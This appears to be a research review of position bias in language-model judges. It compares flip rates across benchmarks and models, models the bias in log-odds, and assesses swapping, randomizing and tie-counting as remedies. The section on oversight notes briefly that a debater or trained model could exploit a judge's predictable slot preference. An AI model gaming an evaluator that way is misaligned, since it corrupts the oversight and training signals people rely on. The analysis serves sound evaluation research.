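In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the reference verdicts are experts' preferences, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They also repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero for 17 of the judges. The table gives results for six of them. The rerun figures are upper limits, calculated from how often single runs agreed with the majority verdict.

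| Judge | MT-Bench: changed by a rerun (at most) | MT-Bench: changed by a swap | JudgeBench: changed by a rerun (at most) | JudgeBench: changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1% | 18.9% | 3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 12.2% | 10% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 11.4% | 7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 4.1% | 7% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 3.8% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 3.5% | 2% | 2.0% |

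Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest repeatability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, yet swapping the answers changed their verdicts at least ten times as often as rerunning the prompt did. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. Both models are widely used, and a developer who checked only repeatability would have picked them as the two best judges. But for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, noise could account for nearly all the changed verdicts after a swap.

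Norman and colleagues also give all 21 judges a position-bias score, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They define it as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, so it doesn't show which position the judge favours. The size of the score is also hard to interpret, so the flip rates are safer to rely on. In a forced choice, the score can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen's is slightly more than its whole flip rate. This may be because the judges could declare ties, or the scores may be on a different scale from the one described.

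Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the median flip rate rose from 9% to 17%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. Many of JudgeBench's questions are hard, and a judge that can't work out which answer is correct has little besides position to base its choice on.

### Answers that are close in quality

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied how close the answers were in quality. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

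All 13 judges were much less consistent on the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, changed its verdict on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat went from 14.3% to 43.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 22.1% to 57.3%. The paper's abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its results table supports this only for Gemini. When Feng and colleagues had a model other than Gemini write the hard answers, the judge they retested changed its verdict about as often, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from Gemini's style.

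These rates include random inconsistency and changes between a winner and a tie. Feng and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two judges and got almost identical averages, but an average can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change.

Twenty graduate-level annotators also took the test, and their judgements differed between the two orders on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. A different person judged each order, to prevent anyone from remembering the pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and are not a human benchmark for position bias.

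Even if a judge's position bias stayed the same, its flip rate would be higher for answers closer in quality. Suppose coming first always multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 2.7, which is a position bias *b* of 1. If the judge considers two answers equally good, swapping them will flip its verdict 61% of the time. If it prefers one answer by about seven to one on the merits, the flip rate falls to 29%, and at 55 to one it falls to 5%. A low flip rate may therefore mean that the judge has little bias, or just that the test pairs were easy.

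Lech Mazur's benchmark (2026) uses even more closely matched pairs. Two language models each make the same small edit to a short story, and the judge compares the edited versions without knowing what the edit was meant to achieve. As of April 2026, the median judge changed its choice when the order was swapped in 45% of the pairs where it named a winner in both orders. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%.

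The median flip rate is below 50%, the most that noise alone would produce, so it doesn't show position bias by itself. But the judges also favoured the story shown first. According to *Ingest*, a set of notes on the benchmark's published data, the 27 judges saw 193 pairs in both orders and picked the first story 63.3% of the time on average. Noise can't explain that, because every story appeared first once. GPT-5.4's flip rate of 66% is also too high for noise alone. If it had no preference between the stories, it would have to pick one position about 79% of the time to flip that often.

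GPT-5.4 was also one of the two models that edited the stories. A preference for its own edits doesn't explain the result, since that preference would have made the verdicts more consistent.

A low flip rate in this benchmark can also be misleading. Xiaomi's MiMo model flipped on 19.8% of the pairs it decided, but it named a winner in both orders on only 54.9% of pairs and called ties in about 30% of its verdicts. It may have avoided many flips by declining to choose. Order also affected some pairs much more than others, and the flip rate across judges reached 87.5% for a pair called "midnight bakery".

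### Summaries, advertisements and legal cases

The most extreme result for a widely used model comes from a comparison of news summaries. Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature zero. Each judge read the article, then both summaries, and had to reply with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. The last column converts the researchers' estimates of position bias into odds.

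| Judge | First summary won twice | Second summary won twice | Coming second multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 110 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 1.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between summaries almost entirely by position. In 795 pairs, it picked the same slot before and after the summaries were swapped, and in 794 of those it picked the second slot. Random choices would have split those pairs roughly evenly between the two slots.

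Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position, since the plausible range for its bias includes zero. But the counts suggest that it slightly favoured the second summary, because 106 tosses of a fair coin would split as unevenly as 38 to 68 less than one time in a hundred. The effect is still tiny compared with Haiku's.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a chatbot's reply that differed only in whether an advertisement appeared before the reply, early in it, late in it or after it. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which made the advertisement easier to notice. Swapping the order of the two versions changed 31% of verdicts on average. The rate was 29% when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and 34% when it didn't.

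All eight judges changed at least 24% of their verdicts, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had flipped on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs. Some of the changes were probably noise, since the versions shared nearly all their text and a judge with no clear preference may answer differently on a rerun. Even so, the two models' consistency on JudgeBench was a poor guide to how often they would change their verdicts here.

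A language model that decides legal cases by the position of the arguments can appear to be judging independently. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 judge set-ups 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the original judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. Each judge gave its verdict by naming the party that should win, so a preference for the letter A couldn't influence the result.

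Suttle and Lillis measured how easily each judge was persuaded by checking how often the better advocate won, whichever party it represented. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. A judge at the low end might be weighing the law for itself and ignoring clever presentation, or it might be deciding by position. A judge that decided two thirds of its cases by who appears first, and favoured the better advocate in 90% of the rest, would pick that advocate in only 63% of all cases, because position favours each advocate equally often.

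To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis varied the order of the parties and ran trials with only one side's argument. They conclude that at least some models may appear to resist persuasion because they fail to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

### One judge, many flip rates

Putting the studies side by side shows how little one flip rate says about a judge:

| Comparison | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
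|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench answers | 12.7% | 12.3% | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| JudgeBench answers | 38.0% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| SAGE, answers from different models | 16.4% | – | – | – |
| SAGE, answers from one model | 50.2% | – | – | – |
| News summaries | 30.0% | 79.5% | – | – |
| Advertisement placement | – | – | At least 24% | At least 24% |
| Near-identical stories | – | – | – | 66.3% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. The figures for summaries count only pairs where the same slot won twice, the figure for stories leaves out pairs with a tie, and the others count any change of verdict. But these differences in counting are too small to explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 12% of pairs in one study and nearly 80% in another. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost the same on MT-Bench, and a developer couldn't predict Haiku's behaviour on summaries from those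 results.

How closely matched the two answers are probably explains much of the variation for GPT-5.4. If it had no preference between the stories, its 66% flip rate on them implies a position bias that would also produce its 11% flip rate on MT-Bench, provided it typically preferred one MT-Bench answer by about 30 to one. This is only a consistency check, because real pairs vary and GPT-5.4 ran with high reasoning effort on the stories and none on MT-Bench. Still, the two results don't require GPT-5.4 to be more biased when judging fiction.

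Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on 22 tasks and found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affected position bias, while prompt length had little effect.

The task can also matter, independently of how close the two answers are, and its effect can differ between judges. On the hard version of SAGE, GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 29% of mathematics pairs but 57% of pairs testing whether an answer followed precise instructions. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict more often on mathematics (65%) than on precise instructions (50%). Perhaps a stronger model can settle a mathematical question by checking the working, while the weaker one has to guess.

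Judges also differ in which position they favour. Most of Mazur's judges favoured the first story, but Mistral Large 3 favoured the second. In the summary comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini both favoured the second summary. A small change to the prompt can even reverse a judge's preference. Zarei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the summaries came before the article, and the first when they came after it. A correction based on one prompt could therefore make the bias worse on another.

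The evidence on whether reasoning makes judges more consistent is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort from low to high. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, changed 40% of its verdicts on hard pairs, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-5.4 came last in Mazur's benchmark even with high reasoning effort.

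Reasoning may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did so differently in two studies. Norman and colleagues switched its reasoning off, and it had the second-worst bias score of 21 judges. In SAGE, where Feng and colleagues apparently left its reasoning on, it was the second steadiest of 13. The pairs and the competing judges also differed, so this is weak evidence. Norman and colleagues had expected three models designed for reasoning to show little bias, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but this is a weak test of reasoning because they had turned it off or cut it to a minimum.

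### Stronger and newer judges

Stronger judges are less likely to flip, or change their verdict when the answers swap places, on questions with a correct answer. Across the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues reran on JudgeBench, the rank correlation between flip rate and agreement with the correct answers is about −0.9. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a judge that picks the correct answer in both orders can't have flipped. A model that got better at mathematics would look less biased on mathematical questions even if its preference for the first slot stayed the same.

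It is therefore more revealing to look at comparisons that depend on taste, or where the answers are very close. Here newer models have improved less reliably:

- From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flip rate fell from 18% to 11% on JudgeBench but rose from 8% to 11% on MT-Bench.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet improved on both between versions 4 and 4.6, from 15% to 9% on JudgeBench and from 7% to 4% on MT-Bench.
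- DeepSeek-V3.1 was no steadier than the earlier DeepSeek-V3 on SAGE's easy pairs and barely steadier on the hard ones.
- Qwen3-4B, a very small model, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both versions of SAGE.

Judges have not clearly become more consistent since 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers from a single model, GPT-3.5, much like the hard pairs in SAGE. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of them when the order was swapped. Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25% of SAGE's hard pairs, and GPT-5-Chat on 44%. The newer judges may have had a harder task, since two answers from a good model often differ less in quality than two from GPT-3.5. If so, the judges could have improved without changing their verdicts less often.

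As language-model judges have improved, they seem to have become less dependent on position when they can tell which answer is better. There is much less evidence that their preference for one position has weakened when they can't. Training often relies on these close comparisons because the competing answers tend to come from the same model.

The newest judges in these studies date from about the middle of 2026, so the results are not direct evidence about the flagship models released that autumn. Results differ even within one generation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to unbiased on news summaries, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed at least 24% of its verdicts on where to put an advertisement.

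## Position bias compared with the pull of the correct answer

If a judge changes its verdict on 40% of pairs when the answers swap places, the effect on its accuracy depends on which pairs those are. Position bias lowers accuracy when it overrides a verdict that would otherwise probably have been right, but not when the judge would have been guessing anyway, because it then only replaces one random choice with another.

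Neither the flip rate nor the judge's accuracy on flipped pairs can distinguish these cases. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B) flipped on 31–50% of 534 JudgeBench pairs. Their verdicts in the first order were right on about half of the flipped pairs, compared with 60–69% of the stable pairs.

When swapping the answers flips a judge's verdict, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong. Accuracy on the flipped pairs therefore can't show whether the judge was guessing or favored the correct answer but had a stronger position bias. Random inconsistency is an unlikely explanation for the flips, since repeating the identical prompt on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

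Combined with the flip rates, the result for stable pairs implies that each judge was right only about 55–63% of the time across the two orders. Most of these questions were probably too hard for these judges.

### How sure the judge was

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. It also describes a separate test of one such model, Jev, in which reversing the two answers mostly changed verdicts that Jev was unsure of. The reversal flipped 46% of the verdicts Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of 0.9 or more.

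The size of the position bias limits how confident a judge can be in a verdict that flips when the order is swapped. In the log-odds model, where *d* is the pull of the better answer and *b* is the position bias, a judge without noise flips only if *b* is larger than *d*, so its confidence in a flipped verdict can't exceed 2*b* in log-odds. A probability of 0.9 is 2.2 in log-odds, so a verdict given at 0.9 can flip only if *b* is above 1.1. Jev's bias must rarely have been that large. Khan and colleagues saw GPT-4-Turbo make reversals at over 98% confidence, which would require a *b* of about 1.9 if its stated confidence were accurate, but it wasn't.

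A model whose choice flips when the answers swap places may still have some knowledge of which is better. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged each typed model's probabilities over both orders, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points compared with asking once. No model flipped on more than 24% of pairs in the main version of the test. For the model that gained most, averaging must therefore have picked the better answer on roughly 60% or more of the flipped pairs, so position had been overriding some real, if weak, knowledge. The model that gained nothing may have been purely guessing on the pairs it flipped.

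### Closely matched answers

Shi and colleagues plotted how consistent judges were against how often each candidate model beat a fixed baseline. The curve was a parabola for every judge they plotted. Consistency is lowest when the candidate wins about half the time and rises as its win rate approaches 0% or 100%.

They also used regression to compare possible causes. On MT-Bench, leaving out either the quality gap between the answers or the identity of the judge model increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, the quality gap mattered about as much, but the choice of judge mattered far more. The quality gap explained much less about which slot a judge favoured. Leaving it out increased the unexplained variation in slot preference by only 1.5% on MT-Bench and 3% on DevBench.

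The parabola probably exaggerates the effect, because Shi and colleagues calculated the quality gap from the same verdicts, counting each flipped pair as half a win for each side. If a candidate has a 90% win rate, at most 20% of its pairs can have flipped, so its consistency must be at least 80%. A judge could produce part of the curve even if its flips had nothing to do with quality. Suppose it decides some pairs by position and the rest by content, and picks the better candidate's answer in 90% of those it decides by content. If it decides 10% of pairs by position in one task and 50% in another, its consistency will be 90% and 50%, and the better candidate's win rate will be 86% and 70%. The smaller measured gap in the second task will seem to have caused the inconsistency, although the judge's greater use of position caused both.

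Judges were also less consistent on the SAGE test's hard pairs, which Feng and colleagues had chosen in advance, so the relationship is still real.

### Putting both effects on one scale

Comparing the two effects requires the judge's accuracy in each order. In the detective-story debates, human judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The odds of a correct judgment were therefore 1.70 and 0.69 to one, or 0.53 and −0.36 in log-odds. Half the sum of the log-odds is the pull of the correct answer, about 0.08, and half their difference is the effect of order, about 0.45.

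Order therefore had about five times as much influence as correctness in that sample, but each story had only one speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some or all of that gap. The ratio is also imprecise. Even if the 369 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the pull of the correct answer would run from −0.13 to 0.29. Correctness might have had no influence, or order might have had only 1.3 times as much influence as correctness.

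Claude Opus 4.6 is the opposite case on JudgeBench, where the questions were easy for it. Norman and colleagues found that it agreed with the reference on 95.6% of pairs and changed its verdict on 2.2% when the answers were swapped. Accuracy in the two orders can't differ by more than the flip rate, so the largest possible gap is between 96.7% in one order and 94.5% in the other. Those accuracies give a pull of 3.1 and a position bias of at most 0.27, so the pull of the correct answer was more than eleven times as strong as the position bias.

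### Accuracy in both orders on benchmarks

Some benchmarks can't be used for this comparison because they always put the correct answer first. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its benchmark did this, and that most judges got a perfect score that reflected only the order of the answers. The current version shows every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks A scores 50%.

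Other tests use order-consistent accuracy, which counts a judge as correct only if it picks the right answer in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this "consistent accuracy", and *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls it "pair accuracy" and reports it alongside accuracy in a single random order. When the judge must choose one answer, order-consistent accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy by half the flip rate, because each flipped pair counts as wrong instead of half right.

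That makes it possible to estimate the gap for the judges Norman and colleagues tested on JudgeBench. The last two columns assume the worst case, in which every flip favours the same slot.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Pull of the correct answer | Position bias, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 87.8% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
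| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 74.9% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 76.0% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 69.5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 48.6% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 46.2% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The gap ranges from 1 to 19 percentage points. Position could have outweighed correctness overall only for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B. The estimates ignore ties and treat all questions as equally difficult, which makes both effects look smaller than they are on a typical pair. A judge that guesses at random has an order-consistent accuracy of 25%, so a low score doesn't prove bias.

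On the same scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second slot by 2.35 when Zhang and colleagues had it compare news summaries, compared with a bias of at most about 0.6 on JudgeBench. For a news summary to win from the first slot, Haiku had to prefer it on its merits by more than ten to one.

Lukassen and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on how answer order affects judges' accuracy. They used 439 questions, ranging from code to role play, and put the better answer first in half of them, then swapped every pair. The percentages in the table are approximate because they combine each judge's average accuracy with how far its choices moved after the swap. A negative bias means the judge favoured the answer shown second.

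| Judge | Right when the better answer came first | Right when it came second | Pull of the better answer | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 35% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 54% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Tev1 4B (typed decision model) | 58% | 76% | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76% | 69% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71% | 71% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 76% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
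| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 79% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Position affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices about four times as much as answer quality did. For the five language models from 2026, results differed between the two orders by at most 7 points, and for four of them by about 1 point or less. If the better answer had always come first, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have looked nearly as accurate as GPT-6.1 Sol.

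The "better" answer in this test is the one preferred in a training dataset, and nobody has proved it correct. Some rejected answers may be just as good, so an accuracy of 80% may partly reflect doubtful labels. The judges also had to explain their verdicts briefly and were told to ignore the order, which may have helped.

A judge with no position bias on average can still favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured neither slot overall, yet swapping the answers changed about 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did (95% interval 2 to 9). This excess is roughly the average squared change in the judge's probability of picking a given answer when the order is swapped, so 6 in 100 corresponds to a typical change of about 25 percentage points per pair.

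Liu and colleagues show in *OSCAR* that if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, a statistical model that leaves out position will estimate its sensitivity to small differences in quality at only about 36% of the true value. They therefore question an apparent pattern among eight judges, in which those with the strongest preference for one position had the lowest published sensitivity. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after correcting for position.

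### Does order matter most where oversight is hardest?

These results suggest an argument about overseeing AI systems:

1. People and weaker models most need help judging questions they can't answer well themselves, where the correct answer has little pull on them.
2. Their position bias doesn't weaken along with that pull.
3. The same position bias changes more verdicts when the pull is weak.
4. So order matters most where oversight is hardest.

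The log-odds model implies that the same position bias changes more verdicts when the pull of the correct answer is weak. The table shows this for a judge with a constant position bias of 1. The last column shows how much average accuracy falls when the correct answer is equally likely to be in either slot.

| Accuracy without bias | Correct answer in the favoured slot | Correct answer in the other slot | Loss of average accuracy |
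|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% | 0 points |
| 73% | 88% | 50% | 4 points |
| 88% | 95% | 73% | 4 points |
| 98% | 99% | 95% | 1 point |

The claim that the correct answer has little pull on hard questions is nearly true by definition, but which questions are hard depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini flipped about three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. If a judge can work out the answer, a difficult problem with one right answer may be easier to judge than a matter of taste. Debate is also meant to make it easier to judge questions that are hard to answer.

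Less evidence supports the claim that position bias persists as the pull of the correct answer weakens. Khan and colleagues found that position affected people more when they saw only the two answers than when they had also read a debate. That fits a constant bias, but it also fits a bias that weakens more slowly than the pull. A weak pull doesn't guarantee position bias. Yagubyan tested two judges on 29 deliberately close pairs. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of them, but GPT-4.1-mini's did so on only 17, which could easily be chance.

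Another possible explanation is that a judge's verdicts flip only on questions it can't answer. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that inconsistency and disagreement with human judges both depend on how closely matched a pair is. The closest pairs also tend to matter least when ranking systems, so a judge that flips often could still rank them well.

Some pairs are evidently difficult for many judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typed decision model flipped after a swap on 32% of the pairs where another such model had flipped, compared with 14% of the pairs where the other had been stable. The overlap between the language models from 2026 was modest, with figures of 14% and 9%.

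*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models answering multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test. Shuffling the options changed whether frontier models were right on 0.5–6.2% of questions, compared with 25–30% for small models. Shuffling turned wrong answers right about as often as it turned right answers wrong, which the study takes as evidence of randomness. This is weak evidence, because a model that always favoured option C would show the same balance if shuffling moved correct answers into and out of C equally often. The models also chose the five letters at rates that didn't differ significantly from equal, which is stronger evidence.

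When the order is random, position bias does not lower the average accuracy of a judge that would otherwise be guessing, as the first row of the table shows. It lowers accuracy most on questions of medium difficulty, where the judge has a useful preference that the bias can override.

But ignorance can't explain why one slot wins more often. An unbiased judge that guessed would be right equally often in both orders, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was about 39 points higher when the better answer came first. A debater or a trained model can also exploit a predictable preference if its place in the order is fixed. In the table, the side in the favoured slot wins 73% of the contests that the judge would otherwise decide by guessing, and these are the contests in which the judge is least able to notice that the wrong side has won.

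A direct test would vary the difficulty of the questions while keeping the judge, the prompt and the type of question the same, and measure accuracy in each order at each difficulty level. If position bias stays constant, the gap between the two accuracies should widen as the questions get harder, while *b* stays about the same. If flips are only a sign that the judge can't answer the question, they should become more common as difficulty increases, without consistently favouring either slot.

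## Whether swapping or randomizing order removes the effect

A developer whose judge favours the first answer can randomize which answer comes first or show the judge every pair in both orders. Both methods change which answers benefit from this preference, but neither makes the judge's preference weaker.

The case for a random order runs as follows:

1. A coin toss makes the order independent of which answer is correct.
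2. Both texts stay the same in either order.
3. The favoured slot helps a wrong answer exactly as much as a right one.
4. Competitors can't adapt to their position.
5. Only the average over many verdicts matters.
6. So a random order removes position bias.

When a judge compares two finished answers, the first two premises are easy to satisfy. The rest are harder, and the conclusion also depends on what is being averaged.

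### What averaging recovers

Suppose a judge's pull towards the correct answer, *d*, is 0.85 and its bias towards the first slot, *b*, is 1.5. Without the bias, it would be right 70% of the time. With the bias, the log-odds of a right verdict are 2.35 when the correct answer comes first and −0.65 when it comes second, so the judge is right 91% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. If the order is random, it is right 63% of the time, the average of the two.

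Randomizing the order makes the contest fair by giving both answers the same chance of the better slot, but it doesn't restore the 7 percentage points of lost accuracy. Although the bias is equal in log-odds for right and wrong answers, coming first raises the correct answer's chance of winning by only 21 percentage points, while coming second lowers it by 36, because a judge that is usually right has more accuracy to lose than to gain.

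Judging each pair in both orders gives the developer more to work with. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge is right twice on 31% of pairs, wrong twice on 6%, and flips on the other 63%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the accuracy.) The developer can then combine the verdicts in several ways:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict in a random order | 63% | 100% |
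| Both orders, keeping only stable verdicts | 85% | 37% |
| Both orders, with a coin toss for each flip | 63% | 100% |
| Both orders, averaging the log-odds | 70%, as for an unbiased judge | 100% |

In this model, position bias reduces how many verdicts survive the swap but doesn't change how accurate those verdicts are. The biased judge gives stable verdicts on 37% of pairs and is right on 85% of them. An unbiased judge with the same pull toward the better answer would give stable verdicts on 58% of pairs and would also be right on 85% of them.

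If a coin toss decides the pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped, accuracy stays at 63% on average, because exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is right. The second reading only shows which pairs are doubtful.

Averaging the log-odds does better because the bias cancels. The average of 2.35 and −0.65 is 0.85, which is *d*. But this requires the judge's probabilities, or enough repeated verdicts to estimate them. An unbiased judge giving a single verdict at log-odds of 0.85 would also score 70%. A developer who always picks the answer with the higher averaged log-odds will still be wrong on some pairs, because the pull varies and is sometimes towards the wrong answer. If every pair had a pull of 0.85, the developer would never be wrong.

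A developer who only needs to pick a winner can average the probabilities instead. The average of 91% and 34% is still above 50%, and in this model the two kinds of average always pick the same answer. They give different estimates of how strong the preference is, which matters for ratings and rewards.

Averaging log-odds also gives a lot of weight to extreme probabilities, and some judges state extreme probabilities too readily. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 98% chance in one order and 10% in the other. The averaged log-odds correspond to 70%. If the judge is overconfident and its 98% should be 90%, the two orders cancel exactly, leaving no preference. Khan and colleagues saw GPT-4-Turbo reverse itself with high confidence, so this could plausibly happen.

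A swap test also cannot check whether the favoured slot helps right and wrong answers equally. Testing both orders gives two measurements, but an unequal bias has three unknowns: the judge's preference for the right answer, the help the slot gives a right answer, and the help it gives a wrong one. If wrong answers gain more, the log-odds of choosing the right answer, averaged over the two orders, will understate how well the judge understands the questions.

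### Khan and Kenton on judging both orders

Khan and colleagues recommend having the judge evaluate every debate transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Kenton and colleagues tested both orders in their 2024 study and found that using both slightly reduced variance but did not significantly change average accuracy. It also did not change the average chosen position. They concluded that randomizing the position is enough and that judging everything twice doubles the work for little benefit.

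A footnote in Kenton and colleagues' paper explains much of the disagreement with Khan and colleagues. Khan's single-order setting always put the correct answer first, which Kenton and colleagues learned directly from the researchers. Kenton's single-order setting randomized the position, so the two groups were comparing the use of both orders with different baselines.

With the judge in the worked example, accuracy in Khan's comparison would fall from 91% to 63% once the second order was included. In Kenton's, it would be 63% either way. Khan's group needed to use both orders, or at least randomize the order, because its single order violated the first premise. Its main results with model judges used both orders, so the fixed placement didn't inflate them.

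Kenton's finding of no difference between using one random order and averaging both orders doesn't show that position bias is harmless. The two methods have the same expected accuracy however biased the judge is. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would score 50% by either method. A developer who wants only the average accuracy can still get an unbiased estimate from one random order.

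With a budget of 200 verdicts, a researcher could judge 200 questions once each or 100 questions in both orders. If the effect of order is about the same on every question, judging in both orders gives a more precise figure whenever half the gap between the two accuracies is larger than the standard deviation of accuracy across questions. Half the gap is 28 points in the worked example, so swapping would probably be more precise there. For a judge with a gap of 4 points, judging 200 questions once each would be more precise.

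The case for swapping is stronger in debates, because adding a question requires generating a new debate, while swapping only requires judging an existing one again. Kenton and colleagues didn't get this benefit because they generated new debates for the reverse order. With human judges, a different person has to judge the second order.

Researchers who judge each question in only one order can improve on a coin toss, without any extra judgments, by putting the correct answer first in exactly half the questions, chosen at random. Across 47 questions, the number in Khan's human test set, a fair coin will typically put the correct answer first in 43% to 57% of cases. With the judge in the example, an imbalance of that size moves measured accuracy by about 4 points.

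Randomizing the order of answers reveals when a fixed order has made a poor judge look good, but it can't make the judge better. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several reward models, which score answers for use in training, with the answers in their original order, reversed and shuffled. On a benchmark about following instructions, a model called RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in another. A random order would give about 53%, barely better than guessing.

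### Counting flips as ties

The usual rule, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is to accept a verdict that stays the same in both orders and record a tie when it changes. Many developers do this instead of discarding the pairs whose verdict changes or picking a winner by coin toss. If a tie gives each side half a point, the average score is the same as with a coin toss, without the added randomness.

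This rule is sensible for comparing two systems, because a judge that always picks the first slot then gives neither system an advantage. But the rule also shrinks every real preference the judge has. In the worked example, the correct answer scores 63%, or 13 points above an even split, when an unbiased judge would put it 20 points above. Counting only the stable pairs overstates the preference, putting it at 35 points.

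Awuni and colleagues ran into both problems while measuring whether judges favour answers from models in their own family, such as a Qwen judge favouring a Qwen answer. Each comparison split one point between two answers, with half going to each if the verdict flipped when the order was swapped. Judges gave answers from their own family an average of 0.55 points and other answers 0.48, a preference of 0.067. On pairs where the verdict was stable, the preference was 0.211, about three times as large.

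Neither figure is the true preference. More than half the pairs flipped, and every flip counted as no preference, so 0.067 is probably too low. The 0.211 figure uses only the stable pairs, which are not a fair sample. Gemma flipped on 79% of its pairs, so Qwen's judges contributed many more stable pairs than Gemma's did. Awuni and colleagues say that 0.211 is neither a corrected estimate nor a bound. A rough check supports their caution, because multiplying 0.211 by the 44.6% of pairs that were stable gives 0.094, not 0.067. Counting flips as ties therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between the two figures. The change in the mix of judges and pairs presumably explains the rest.

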